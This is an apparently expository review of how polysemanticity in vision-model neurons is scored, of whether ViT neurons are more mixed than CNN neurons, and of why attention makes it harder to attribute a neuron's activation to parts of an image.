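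Reading the clarity and polysemanticity scores together helps, because clarity separates the stray violin from the even split. However, higher clarity does not always come with lower polysemanticity. In the SemanticLens study, Dreyer and colleagues trained one ResNet-34 to distinguish 26 classes and another to distinguish only animals from objects. The 26-class network had both higher average clarity (44.3 per cent against 37.4) and higher average polysemanticity (91.9 against 85.3). *DUNE* (2026), which applies both scores to units from DINOv2, found a similar disagreement when ranking methods for separating concepts. The method with the best clarity had only the second-best polysemanticity.

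### Comparing the scores with human judgement

Dreyer and colleagues recruited more than 218 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to check whether their scores match what people see. For polysemanticity, they showed each participant the 20 patches that activated a neuron most strongly and asked how many themes the patches had. They scored "one" as 0, "two" and "three or more" as 1, and "no common theme" as 0.5. Each task also included a control with patches from either one clear neuron or a mixture of two. After they discarded participants who often got the control wrong, 85 of 108 sets of answers remained.

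Across the studies, correlations between the scores and human judgements exceeded 0.74. The polysemanticity score matched people's answers better than clarity did, and better than a measure of how much clarity improves after clustering, which is close to the approach in *PURE*.

This is good evidence that the score captures what people see in a set of patches. But the participants saw only strongly activating patches, so both they and the score would have missed any meaning absent from those patches. All the neurons came from ResNets, so the studies don't show that the score works equally well for ViTs.

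In another task run by Dreyer and colleagues, participants saw three sets of ten images, two of which came from the same neuron, and had to find the odd set out. They were right 85.6 per cent of the time. Choosing the pair of sets with the most similar embeddings gave the right answer more than 97 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that comparing embeddings may be more reliable than asking people, but acknowledge that online participants often hurry.

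Another human test, the *forced-choice task*, measures whether people can predict a neuron's response. Participants study some images that activate the neuron strongly and some that activate it weakly, then pick which of two new images they think activates it more. Guessing would give 50 per cent correct, and a higher score means participants learned something about the neuron from the examples.

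This task doesn't measure how many meanings a neuron has. If the examples for the lipstick-and-boar neuron include both groups, the participant can recognise a boar as easily as a lipstick and could get every answer right. If the examples include only lipsticks and half the test pairs contain a boar, the participant has to guess on those pairs and will get about 75 per cent right. A monosemantic neuron with a subtle theme could produce the same score. The difficulty also depends on which weakly activating image the researchers choose, since an image of plain sky is easier to rule out than one of a pig.

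### A score calibrated against chance

A clustering algorithm told to find two groups will find two, even if every picture shows a dog. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) tries to correct for this by comparing each neuron with what chance would produce. The method takes the 50 patches that activate a CNN channel most strongly, embeds them with CLIP and tries splitting them into two to five clusters. Its Polysemanticity Index (PSI) combines three measurements of these clusters.

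The first is the *silhouette* score, which measures how separate the clusters are. For each patch, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

averaged over all patches. In the dog-and-violin example, if distance is 1 minus similarity, $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.8, so $s$ is 0.75. Gupta and Kumar keep the number of clusters with the highest average.

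The second measurement compares the clusters with the images' class labels to see how closely they match. The third uses CLIP's text encoder to find the two phrases, out of 1,602, that best fit each cluster, and takes the difference between how well they fit. A large difference means one phrase describes the cluster much better than any other.

For each measurement $X$, they also compute scores for randomised data, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1:

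$$\hat{X} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(X-\mu)/\sigma}}$$

A chance-level measurement becomes 0.5. PSI is the product of the three numbers, so a neuron at chance on all three scores 0.125, and only a neuron that scores high on all three can approach 1.

Gupta and Kumar applied PSI to the last two stages of ResNet-50, layer3 and layer4. The channels in layer4 scored much higher, with a median above the scores of three-quarters of the channels in layer3. One high-scoring channel in layer4 responded to both columns and foliage in nearly equal numbers. Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity increases with depth.

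The difference between the layers may also partly reflect how closely their features match ImageNet's classes. The highest-scoring channels in layer3 respond to textures and patterns, such as fur or latticework, which appear in many classes. Those in layer4 respond to features closer to the classes themselves, such as dog faces and car wheels. A layer3 channel that mixed fur with latticework could have two distinct clusters and still score poorly, because neither cluster would match particular classes.

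The other two measurements also have problems. The phrases show whether each cluster is easy to name, but the formula doesn't require the names to differ. For the silhouette, Gupta and Kumar describe creating randomised data by rotating all of a neuron's embeddings together. Rotation preserves the distances between embeddings, so it shouldn't change the silhouette, apart from any randomness in the clustering. Yet they report that the silhouette alone perfectly separates real channels from randomised ones in layer4, which this procedure can't explain.

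The results table gives an AUROC of 0.987 for PSI as a whole in layer4, but the text gives 0.599. AUROC is the probability that a real channel scores higher than a randomised one when each is picked at random, so 0.5 is chance level.

PSI rankings also depend on details of the method, so a neuron near the top of one ranking may be far down another. When the number of patches per neuron was reduced from 50 to 40, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.42 with the original. With 10 patches, the correlation was 0.21. Changing CLIP's text encoder also altered the third measurement, whose old and new values had a correlation of just 0.21.

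Gupta and Kumar tested whether the clusters correspond to things that activate the neuron. They took ten high-scoring channels from layer4 and replaced the patch that activated each channel most strongly. A patch from the same cluster increased the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's typical range. Patches from the channel's other cluster or from an unrelated channel decreased it.

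They treat this as causal evidence for the clusters, but it fits poorly with polysemanticity, because a foliage patch should also activate a channel that responds to both columns and foliage. Perhaps the second meaning is weaker, or the new patch doesn't fit its surroundings. A test on ten channels can't distinguish these explanations.

### Choosing the number of clusters

PSI and the SemanticLens score always assign a neuron at least two clusters. *DPMI* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) proposes a score that estimates the number. For each neuron, it fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters using a Dirichlet process, a statistical model that doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance. The score combines the number of clusters with their average separation, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for two identical distributions and highest for two that don't overlap.

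On a toy benchmark with known correct answers, the DPMI score had an AUROC of 0.877, beat seven alternatives, and had a rank correlation of 0.755 with those answers. The result was weaker on a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, where Fourier analysis gives an independent measure of how mixed each neuron is. DPMI's rank correlation with that measure was only 0.255.

That correlation is very unlikely to be a coincidence (p < $10^{-8}$), but its square is 0.065, so DPMI accounts for less than 7 per cent of the variation in the neurons' ranks. DPMI might help to compare averages over thousands of neurons, but it is a poor guide to any particular one. Estimating the number of clusters contributed modestly to DPMI's accuracy, as removing the part of the model that does this lowered the correlation by 0.040 to 0.045.

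*SPICE*, by Lee, Kwon and colleagues, also sets the number of clusters for each neuron automatically. It avoids the architecture-specific rules that some other methods use to trace a response back through the network, so it can be used on both CNNs and transformers.

Even a perfect count of clusters wouldn't show how many meanings a neuron has, since a dog-head detector could have one cluster for left-facing heads and another for right-facing heads.

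### Meanings outside the top images

A neuron's second meaning may be too rare to appear among 30 or 50 images. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) describes a neuron in the language model GPT2-small whose examples of one behaviour outnumbered those of another by almost 50 to 1. A random sample of 30 examples from such a mixture would have a 55 per cent chance of missing the rare behaviour entirely, and a sample of 100 would have a 14 per cent chance.

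A measure is even less likely to detect a second meaning that also activates the neuron less strongly. To find such meanings, Foote collected examples that reached at least 75 per cent of the neuron's maximum activation and kept the first 100, whether or not they were the strongest. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that PSI can miss meanings that produce only moderate activation, and any score based on the top images has the same limitation.

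Top-activating images also leave out negative values. A CNN channel has none after a ReLU, but a coordinate of a ViT's residual stream can be strongly negative. In the smallest toy model of superposition, one neuron takes the value +1 for one feature and −1 for another. Its top images would all show the first feature, so it would look monosemantic on both SemanticLens scores.

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by treating a unit's positive and negative activations as separate features. A clustering score could similarly include the images with the lowest activations. A ViT study that uses only the highest activations may underestimate how many concepts a residual-stream coordinate mixes.

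### Scoring a picture when the neuron responds to a patch

*SemanticLens* (Dreyer et al.) ranks pictures by a neuron's average value over all positions, whereas *PURE* uses its largest value. Suppose a neuron in ViT-B/16 has a value of 10 on one patch and 0 on the other 195. Its average is about 0.05. A picture where it has a value of 0.5 on every patch would score about ten times higher, although its strongest response is 20 times weaker. Averaging therefore favours pictures where the neuron responds weakly over a large area, and may exclude those that show a small detail the neuron detects. The effect is smaller in the last stage of ResNet-50, where the average covers 49 positions.

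The next problem is deciding which part of each image to embed. If a neuron responds only to gravel, and its top images show lizards on paths and cars in driveways, embeddings of the whole images will probably form two clusters, and the neuron will look polysemantic. If a neuron responds to both dogs and tennis balls, but its top images all show dogs playing with balls, the embeddings may form one cluster, and the neuron will look monosemantic.

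Cropping helps, but it is less straightforward in a ViT. Gupta and Kumar crop each image to the region that can influence a channel at a given position, but in a ViT, attention would make that region the entire image. Dreyer and colleagues use an attribution method to crop images for CNNs. That method wasn't available for ViTs, so for those they enlarge the map of the neuron's values over the patches and crop to where the values are high. The map shows where the neuron is active, which isn't necessarily where the information that activated it came from.

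Some features may have no particular location in an image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) argues that the top-activating images or patches explain a feature only when it is confined to part of the image. That study's features are directions that another model extracts from the activations, but neurons could pose the same difficulty.

### One name per neuron

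Some methods skip the clusters and give each neuron the name that fits it best. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) did this for four ViTs with a tool called CLIP-Dissect. They recorded each neuron's response to about 113,000 pictures, used CLIP to compare the pictures with 20,000 common English words, and gave each neuron the word that best matched the pictures that activated it most strongly. Their neurons are the 768 values that each MLP adds to the residual stream, rather than the 3,072 neurons inside the MLP.

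Labeling neurons this way works well for showing which kinds of concept appear in each layer. In the first layer of one ViT, for example, 19 neurons received the label "green". But a neuron with two meanings may be named after only one of them, as with Network Dissection. It could also receive a vaguer word that partly fits both, or match no word well enough to keep its label.

Dorszewski and colleagues analysed only neurons whose label matched better than the average for their layer, which left about 310 to 330 of the 768. An earlier user study of CLIP-Dissect had found that 20 to 30 per cent of neurons lacked a simple label. The number that Dorszewski and colleagues excluded doesn't provide a similar estimate, because a cut-off at the average will always exclude a large share of neurons, however clear they are. Mixed neurons may also be on both sides of the cut-off, so the number excluded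 isn't a count of polysemantic neurons.

The same problem exists in language models. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* argues that using a single description per neuron limits what can be captured. Its method clusters examples from a range of activation levels and describes each cluster separately.

### Similar to the embedding model, or to the neuron?

All of these scores rely on another network's embeddings to measure similarity. Those embeddings may not capture enough about a specialized subject, so Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions when they examined a model that detects skin cancer. They also warn that the network under study can represent two images very differently even when their content is similar. For example, if a neuron responded to the stripes of both a zebra and a striped boarfish, the embeddings might be close together even though the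 network used different visual features to detect them.

Foote argues that an outside embedding can impose structure the network doesn't use, and therefore clusters examples by the inputs the neuron receives from the previous layer. In GPT2-small, weighting those inputs by the neuron's own weights produced tighter and better-separated clusters than leaving them unweighted. Tighter clusters aren't necessarily more accurate, but this method at least groups examples by what activated the neuron.

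Conversely, one feature can be mistaken for two. Geng and colleagues found a unit in ResNet-50 that responds to fox ears and the tops of churches. They identified the relevant parts of each picture by blurring regions until the unit's activation fell below a threshold, so their evidence goes beyond what the pictures contain. They acknowledge that blurring can also lower the activation by making the picture look unnatural. They count the unit as polysemantic but note that fox ears and church tops are both triangular, which "may explain the reuse".

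Foxes and churches are probably far apart in CLIP's embedding space, so a unit that responds to fox ears and church tops would get a high polysemanticity score even if it only detected triangles pointing upward. Researchers could test this by showing the unit tents, sails and plain drawings of triangles. If it responded to all of them, "pointed triangle" would describe it better than "fox ears and church tops", and the unit would have one meaning.

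## Are ViT neurons in fact more polysemantic than CNN neurons?

Papers on ViTs often say in passing that ViT neurons are more polysemantic than CNN neurons. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) gives this as one of two reasons why ViTs are harder to understand, along with attention. It cites three works in support, but only the SemanticLens study by Dreyer and colleagues compares neurons in vision networks. Of the other two, one sets out a theory of how transformers work and the other studies toy models.

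Kim and colleagues examined only ViTs (one trained on labelled images, one trained with CLIP, and DINOv2), so their own experiments don't test whether ViT neurons are more polysemantic than CNN neurons. The evidence for this claim therefore comes largely from SemanticLens and from an experiment with human participants that Kim and colleagues don't cite for it.

### The comparison in SemanticLens

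Dreyer and colleagues computed their clarity and polysemanticity scores for the penultimate layer, which feeds the final class scores, of several popular networks pretrained on ImageNet. ResNets had higher clarity than ViTs, but smaller and less accurate CNNs also tended to be hard to interpret, so the difference isn't simply between CNNs and ViTs. The study tabulates exact scores only for ResNets and VGGs, an older type of CNN without shortcut connections. It reports the ViT results only in a chart and a verbal summary.

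Among the CNNs, wider and more accurate networks tended to have more specialised, monosemantic neurons. ResNet-101 did well, while VGG-16 had several neurons with more than one role. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a narrow network such as ResNet-18, which has 512 channels in its last stage, may have too few neurons to keep its features separate. The residual stream of ViT-B/16 is much closer in width to the last stage of ResNet-18 than to that of ResNet-50 or ResNet-101. If width has this effect, it could explain some of the ViTs' disadvantage independently of attention.

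They attribute the ViTs' low scores to the lack of ReLUs. After a ReLU, a high value indicates that a pattern is present. Many ViTs don't use ReLUs, so they could superimpose several signals on the same neuron. They cite toy-model work to support this interpretation, but didn't test it by training a ViT with ReLUs. VGG-16 also uses ReLUs, so having them isn't enough to keep neurons monosemantic.

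A simpler explanation is the choice of neurons. In a standard ViT, the layer that feeds the class scores is the residual stream, whose coordinates are likely to be mixed at any width because it has no privileged basis. Comparing these coordinates with ResNet channels, each of which has passed through a ReLU, biases the comparison against the ViT. The result can help someone decide whether to read a ViT's final coordinates one at a time, but it doesn't show that the 3,072 neurons inside each MLP layer are more mixed than CNN channels.

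Dreyer and colleagues averaged each unit's values over all positions, which may have further lowered the ViTs' measured clarity. A ViT that computes its output from the class token doesn't use the patch tokens after the last layer. If they took the average at that point, almost all the averaged values came from tokens that could no longer affect the output. Their cruder cropping of the ViTs' images may also have left in more background, which lowers clarity.

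### How much training changes a CNN's score

The pretrained networks differ in training as well as architecture. To see how much training matters, Dreyer and colleagues trained four CNNs on 26 ImageNet classes, varying one part of the procedure at a time. The table shows some of the larger effects. "BN" is batch normalisation, which rescales each channel. All scores are percentages.

| Network | Change in training | Clarity, before and after | Polysemanticity, before and after |
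|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | add a sparsity penalty | 45.0 → 60.2 | 91.5 → 67.0 |
| ResNet-50 | add a sparsity penalty | 47.7 → 56.4 | 89.3 → 87.7 |
| VGG-13 | add a sparsity penalty | 41.8 → 52.1 | 83.3 → 83.2 |
| VGG-13 (BN) | add a sparsity penalty | 35.6 → 48.0 | 84.8 → 71.8 |
| VGG-13 (BN) | add dropout | 35.5 → 39.6 | 84.7 → 78.4 |
| ResNet-50 | add random cropping and flipping | 46.9 → 44.9 | 85.5 → 90.3 |

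The sparsity penalty adds the average size of the penultimate layer's non-zero activations to the training loss. It lowered ResNet-34's polysemanticity by 24.5 points but had almost no effect on VGG-13's. Even the standard practice of cropping and flipping training images raised ResNet-50's polysemanticity by almost five points.

Two CNNs can also differ considerably when their training is the same. In the dropout experiment, ResNet-34 scored 91.9 for polysemanticity without dropout and VGG-13 scored 83.3, although both have 512 channels in the layer that feeds the classifier. ResNet-50 has four times as many channels and scored 89.6, only slightly below ResNet-34. In these experiments, width made less difference than the type of CNN. VGG-13 had lower polysemanticity than the ResNets but also lower clarity, so how it ranks against them depends on the measure.

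Small differences in polysemanticity between models may be noise. Dreyer and colleagues scored the same ResNet-50 at five stages of a longer training run, and its polysemanticity varied between 85.9 and 90.1 with no clear trend. A gap of two or three points between a single ViT and a single CNN would be smaller than that 4.2-point spread.

Longer training had inconsistent effects on clarity. Among the pretrained networks, a ResNet-50 trained for 600 epochs (passes through the training data) had clearer neurons than one trained for 90. The 90-epoch network uses a neuron for a mop-like texture to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat, while the 600-epoch network has a neuron specific to the Komondor. But in the 26-class experiment, ResNet-34's clarity fell slightly with more training, from 45.7 after about 40 epochs to 43.3 after about 400. Dreyer and colleagues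 suspect that networks are more likely to memorise the smaller dataset.

The mop neuron may have a single meaning that is broader than one class, so a more specialised neuron isn't necessarily purer. Even if a network with many broad neurons like this mixed no unrelated features, it could score worse than one with class-specific neurons.

### Nine networks and 130,000 human answers

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks with the forced-choice task, in which people predict which of two new images activates a neuron more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

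Zimmermann and colleagues wanted to know whether larger models and more data make neurons easier to understand. They had reason to expect this, since a larger network could give more features their own neurons. The networks they studied included GoogLeNet, a small CNN also known as InceptionV1, and several larger CNNs, among them ResNet-50, a wider version of it and DenseNet-201. They also studied a ViT-B trained on ImageNet and CLIP versions of ViT-B and ResNet-50.

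When the examples were photographs, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, although the networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent. ViT and ConvNeXt, a recent CNN, both scored below GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the study. But most differences between networks weren't statistically significant, and Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that none was large enough to matter in practice.

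This comparison is fairer than the one in SemanticLens in one important respect. Zimmermann and colleagues followed Ghiasi and colleagues in taking the ViTs' units only from the MLP layers. They took the CNNs' units from convolutional and normalisation layers and from the outputs of blocks with shortcuts. They chose each unit by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that the many channels in late CNN layers didn't dominate the sample. With these choices, the ViTs' disadvantage was small or absent.

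The scores of about 80 per cent overstate how interpretable all the networks are. In the standard version of the task, one of the two new images is among the most activating in the dataset and the other is among the least. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose images with less extreme activations, performance dropped sharply. The standard version may therefore hide differences between networks at moderate activations, where a neuron's weaker meanings are more likely to appear.

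The task doesn't measure how many unrelated concepts each neuron encodes, so a ViT and a CNN with the same score could still differ in polysemanticity.

### ConvNeXt has no attention

ConvNeXt's low score suggests that attention is not the only reason modern networks score lower than older CNNs. Its designers started from a ResNet and adopted many features of ViTs, but kept convolutions instead of using attention.

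ConvNeXt and ViTs share several other features, including modern training methods, that could make units harder to interpret in both. ConvNeXt uses GELU instead of ReLU and LayerNorm instead of batch normalisation, and it expands its channels fourfold in the middle of each block, much like a ViT's MLP. It also doesn't apply a ReLU after each shortcut, so its running sum resembles a residual stream. However, each block begins by filtering every channel separately, which gives individual channels a special role.

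ConvNeXt's score shows that a low score for a ViT isn't, by itself, evidence about attention. However, ConvNeXt is only one network, and its difference from GoogLeNet is small. Its score also doesn't rule out attention as a contributing cause, since ViT and ConvNeXt could have reached similar scores for different reasons.

### A few very unclear neurons can lower the average

Averages may be the wrong thing to compare. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) describes a 2024 follow-up in which Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the human participants with an automatic measure of how similar images look. The measure agreed with the human results and indicated that networks differ mainly in how many of their neurons are extremely hard to interpret, which the follow-up links to superposition.

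Suppose people score 85 per cent on ordinary neurons and 55 per cent on very unclear ones. A network in which a tenth of the neurons are very unclear would average 82 per cent, and one in which a fifth are would average 79 per cent. The averages differ by three points, about as much as the published scores for ResNet-50 and ViT-B, even though the ordinary neurons in the two networks are equally easy to interpret.

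Small samples make it harder to compare how many very unclear neurons each network has. Zimmermann and colleagues aimed for 84 units per network. If 5 per cent of a network's neurons were very unclear, a sample of that size would contain about four of them, but could easily contain two or six. A reliable comparison would require scoring thousands of neurons per network, which is practical only with an automatic measure.

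Even that wouldn't solve a more basic problem with scoring individual neurons. Colin and colleagues say their earlier work on CNNs showed that superposition affects some networks more than others, so comparing single neurons can hide differences between the features that the networks represent.

### The forced-choice scores have different baselines

Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in the forced-choice task. Participants can sometimes choose correctly without knowing what activates a neuron. If the weakly activating examples all show beaches and one of the two new images is a beach, they can pick the other one.

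To measure how often this works, Colin and colleagues repeated the task for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, a ViT that uses patches 32 pixels wide. They kept the weakly activating examples but replaced the strongly activating ones with examples from the middle of each neuron's ranking, at position 25,000 out of 50,000, which gave little or no information about what activates the neuron. If participants had been relying on the strongly activating examples, they should have been right about half the time.

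They did better than that for both networks, and clearly better for ResNet-50:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 83% | 80% |
| Participants in the control | 62 | 46 |
| Trials in the control | 2,480 | 1,840 |
| Score in the control | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | 58.1–62.0% | 51.3–55.9% |
| Published score minus control score | 23 points | about 26 points |

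ResNet-50's lead disappears if we measure each network against its own baseline. Colin and colleagues report a difference from baseline of 23 points for ResNet-50 and 27 for ViT-B/32 (26.4 when calculated from the rounded percentages in the table), and conclude that the ranking reverses.

The control is good evidence that the published scores can't be compared directly, but the reversal is less certain. The ViT's advantage is 3 or 4 points, with a margin of about 3 points either way from uncertainty in the two control scores alone. The published scores are also uncertain.

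The reversal also depends on subtracting the baseline, and a network with a higher baseline has less room to improve. For ResNet-50, the strongly activating examples closed 23 of the 40 points between the baseline and a perfect score, or 57.5 per cent. For ViT-B/32, they closed 26.4 of 46.4 points, or 56.9 per cent. The two networks are practically equal by this measure, and neither calculation supports the claim that ViT neurons are harder to interpret.

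### Newer automatic comparisons

Two newer methods could compare many more neurons than a study with human participants. One is SPICE, which Lee and colleagues say enables the first systematic comparison of polysemanticity across CNNs and transformers. Their paper was still awaiting publication at ECCV 2026 when Kim and colleagues had already stated as established that ViT neurons are more polysemantic than CNN neurons.

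According to their abstract, Lee and colleagues studied how polysemanticity varies with depth and architecture and how it forms through different pathways in a network. The abstract doesn't indicate whether CNNs or transformers have more polysemantic neurons, so it isn't evidence for either side.

The other method is DPMI, which Gupta and Kumar applied to six architectures. Their main finding is that neurons in language models are more polysemantic than those in vision models, with average scores about 0.8 standard deviations apart ($d = 0.803$). If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a random language neuron would score higher than a random vision neuron about 71 per cent of the time.

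Modern language models are transformers, but they also learn from different data and perform a different task than vision models, so this result may not be due to the architecture. The abstract also groups all the vision models together without naming them, so we can't tell from it whether ViTs differ from CNNs.

Gupta and Kumar report a p-value below $10^{-129}$, which mainly reflects the large number of neurons. Neurons from the same network share its architecture and training, so they aren't independent samples of language or vision models. Six architectures is a small sample for a claim about types of network, however many neurons each contains. Any comparison of a few ViTs with a few CNNs has the same problem.

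### What a fair comparison would have to control

A comparison of ViTs and CNNs should first match the kind of neuron. One could compare MLP neurons with CNN channels, and residual-stream coordinates with the running sums in ResNets, although the second match is imperfect. Reporting the two comparisons separately would help keep readers from generalizing a result about one kind of ViT neuron to all of them.

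Comparing the middle layers of a ViT and a CNN could also give a different answer from comparing their last layers. In ResNet-50, Gupta and Kumar found higher polysemanticity scores in the last stage than in the one before it. Kim and colleagues found that ViT units were generally easier to interpret in early and late layers than in the middle. A fair study would sample layers throughout each network and report results for each one.

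Training data and objective are harder to control with pretrained networks, and they can matter a lot even within one architecture. Colin and colleagues found less interpretable features in ViTs trained with CLIP or DINOv2 than in a ViT of the same size trained on labels. Training the ViTs and CNNs from scratch on the same images and with the same objective, with the optimiser and image augmentation matched as closely as possible, would control for both. Training each architecture at several widths would show whether a difference between them comes from width.

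None of this would isolate the effect of attention, because a ViT and a ResNet differ in many other ways. To isolate it, one could train a third network that replaces each of the ViT's attention layers with a fixed average over neighbouring patches but keeps everything else the same, including the MLP layers, GELUs and residual stream. If the ViT's MLP neurons were more polysemantic than this network's, attention would be the likely cause. If the two networks' neurons were similarly polysemantic but both differed from the ResNet's, the cause would more likely be something the two networks share. The averaging network would probably be less accurate, so one would also have to check that the gap in accuracy didn't explain any difference in polysemanticity.

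The study should score every network the same way, including how it crops images and reduces activations at many positions to one value. It should cover moderate and negative activations as well as the highest ones. A human task would need a separate baseline for each network, like the one Colin and colleagues measured. The study should also report the full distribution of scores, because a few very unclear neurons can skew an average.

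Scoring random mixtures of each layer's neurons, as Bau and colleagues did with AlexNet, would also help. If a ViT's neurons scored much better than the mixtures but still worse than a CNN's neurons, superposition would become a more plausible explanation for their remaining polysemanticity.

Finally, researchers should train each network several times from different random starting points. If separate runs varied as much as ResNet-50 did over the course of training, detecting a two-point difference in polysemanticity with 80 per cent probability would take about ten runs of each architecture.

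## Why is it harder to tell what made a neuron fire when attention comes before it?

Even if ViT and CNN neurons were equally polysemantic, it would still be harder to explain why a ViT neuron fired on a particular picture. Suppose a lipstick-and-boar neuron fires on a photograph of a dressing table. Checking that lipstick was the cause requires an *attribution*, an estimate of how much each input or earlier unit contributed to the neuron's value. After a convolution, the learned weights give these contributions directly, but after attention, some of the weights are ones the network computed from that particular photograph.

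### Fixed weights and computed weights

Before the ReLU, a CNN channel's value is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so each input contributes its weight times its value. If the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5 and the inputs are 3, 1 and 4, the contributions are 6, −1 and 2. Setting the third input to zero lowers the sum by 2 and doesn't change the other two contributions.

Similarly, *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that the output of a whole classical CNN splits exactly into contributions from the pixels and from the network's constants. A ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so for any one picture the network acts as a single large weighted sum. A big enough change to the picture switches some ReLUs on or off, which changes the weights in that sum, so the split doesn't predict the effect of every change. But within one convolution,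 no input can change the weight given to another.

In attention, it can. Each head has three learned matrices, which turn the normalised vector $x_t$ of every token into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_t = W_K x_t, \qquad v_t = W_V x_t$$

The match between token $t$'s query and token $s$'s key is the *score*. The softmax function turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values:

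$$S_{ts} = \frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ts} = \frac{e^{S_{ts}}}{\sum_r e^{S_{tr}}}, \qquad o_t = \sum_s A_{ts}\,v_s$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query, which is 768/12 = 64 in ViT-B/16. The weight $A_{ts}$ has the same role as a convolution's learned weight, but it depends on tokens $t$ and $s$ and, through the denominator, on every other token.

One can still write down a contribution for each token. The head's output passes through a matrix $W_O$ into the residual stream, where the MLP neurons read it. The contribution of token $s$ to neuron $j$ at token $t$, by way of this head, is

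$$A_{ts}\,\frac{w_j\cdot W_O v_s}{\sigma_t}$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the spread by which LayerNorm divides, and $w_j$ includes LayerNorm's other steps. Summed over tokens and heads, together with what was already in the stream and the constants, these terms give exactly the neuron's value before GELU. They show which tokens supplied the content, but they take the attention weights as given.

### A token that writes nothing and still matters

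Suppose one head attends to three tokens with scores of 2, 0 and 0, and each token's value is a single number: 4, 0 and 0. The softmax gives weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the output is 0.79 × 4 ≈ 3.15. If the third token's score rises to 2, the weights become 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47, and the output falls to 1.87.

The third token's value is still 0, so it writes 0.47 × 0 = 0. A *value-only* method, which counts only what each token writes, gives contributions of 1.87, 0 and 0. These add up to the output, as contributions should, but they don't show that the third token has cut the output by two-fifths. Removing that token altogether would raise the output to 3.52.

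Suppose the first token is a patch of lipstick and the third is a mirror, both in an image of a dressing table. A lipstick neuron might not fire because the mirror drew attention weight away from the lipstick. An auditor who looked only at what each patch contributed would miss the mirror's effect, and could conclude that the neuron responds weakly to that kind of lipstick, even though the lipstick's value vector hadn't changed.

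### 5.6 million weights for one picture

Each attention head in ViT-B/16 computes a weight for every ordered pair of its 197 tokens, or 38,809 weights. With 12 heads in each of 12 layers, the model computes about 5.6 million attention weights per picture. These weights change with each picture, whereas a convolution's weights stay fixed, so researchers need to study the convolution's weights only once.

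Each of these weights describes a single step. At each attention layer, information on its way to a neuron in the last layer can stay in its token or arrive from any of 197 tokens through any of 12 heads, which makes 2,365 options. Over 12 layers, this gives roughly $3 \times 10^{40}$ routes, not counting the MLPs. A deep CNN also has an enormous number of routes, and in both kinds of network most of them contribute almost nothing. But in a ViT, researchers have to work out again for each image which routes matter and how much. Kim and colleagues warn that modelling the interactions between hundreds of image tokens produces circuits too large for a person to interpret, and their method bypasses the attention modules.

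### Why an attention map doesn't explain a neuron

A heat map of the attention weights, laid over the picture, can mislead about which patches made a neuron fire. In the three-token example, the first and third tokens would look equally bright, at 0.47 each, although one supplied the whole output and the other none of it.

A more basic problem is that the map isn't specific to a neuron. At each token, a layer of ViT-B/16 has 12 maps and 3,072 MLP neurons that all receive the result, so the same 12 maps would be used to explain a neuron for gravel and a neuron for lipstick. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) make a similar objection about classes in *AttnLRP*. They point out that a map is the same whichever class one wants to explain, and that it shows how the softmax divided its weight but leaves out the other parts of the model.

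*Attention rollout*, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, is meant to trace information through the whole network. It averages the attention maps of all the heads in each layer, adds a term for the shortcut connection, and multiplies the results from the first layer to the last. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that this still ignores the values and the MLPs. It cites earlier work in which transformers performed surprisingly well with hard-coded attention patterns, which suggests that much of a model's ability lies outside its attention patterns.

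An experiment with small ViTs supports this. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, trained ViT-Tiny on 100 ImageNet classes with and without its attention layers. Without them, the network has no attention map to display. It processes every patch on its own and averages the results at the end. It still classified 69.2 per cent of pictures correctly, compared with 78.2 per cent for the full model. The nine-point gap doesn't measure how much an ordinary ViT relies on attention, because a network that never had attention may have learned to compensate.

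Attention maps carry some information about which parts of a picture matter to the model. Mehri and colleagues blanked out the parts that each method ranked as most important and measured how much ViT-B's accuracy fell. A higher score means a better ranking. Averaged over four datasets, a random order scored 26.9 and raw attention 43.1. Rollout, which combines the maps of all layers, did worse than raw attention, at 35.1. The best method in the comparison scored 62.8.

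### Gradients that count twice or cancel out

The *gradient* of a neuron with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the neuron's activation changes when the pixel changes very slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value is a natural way to extend "weight times input" to a deep network, because in a plain weighted sum the gradient for each input is its weight.

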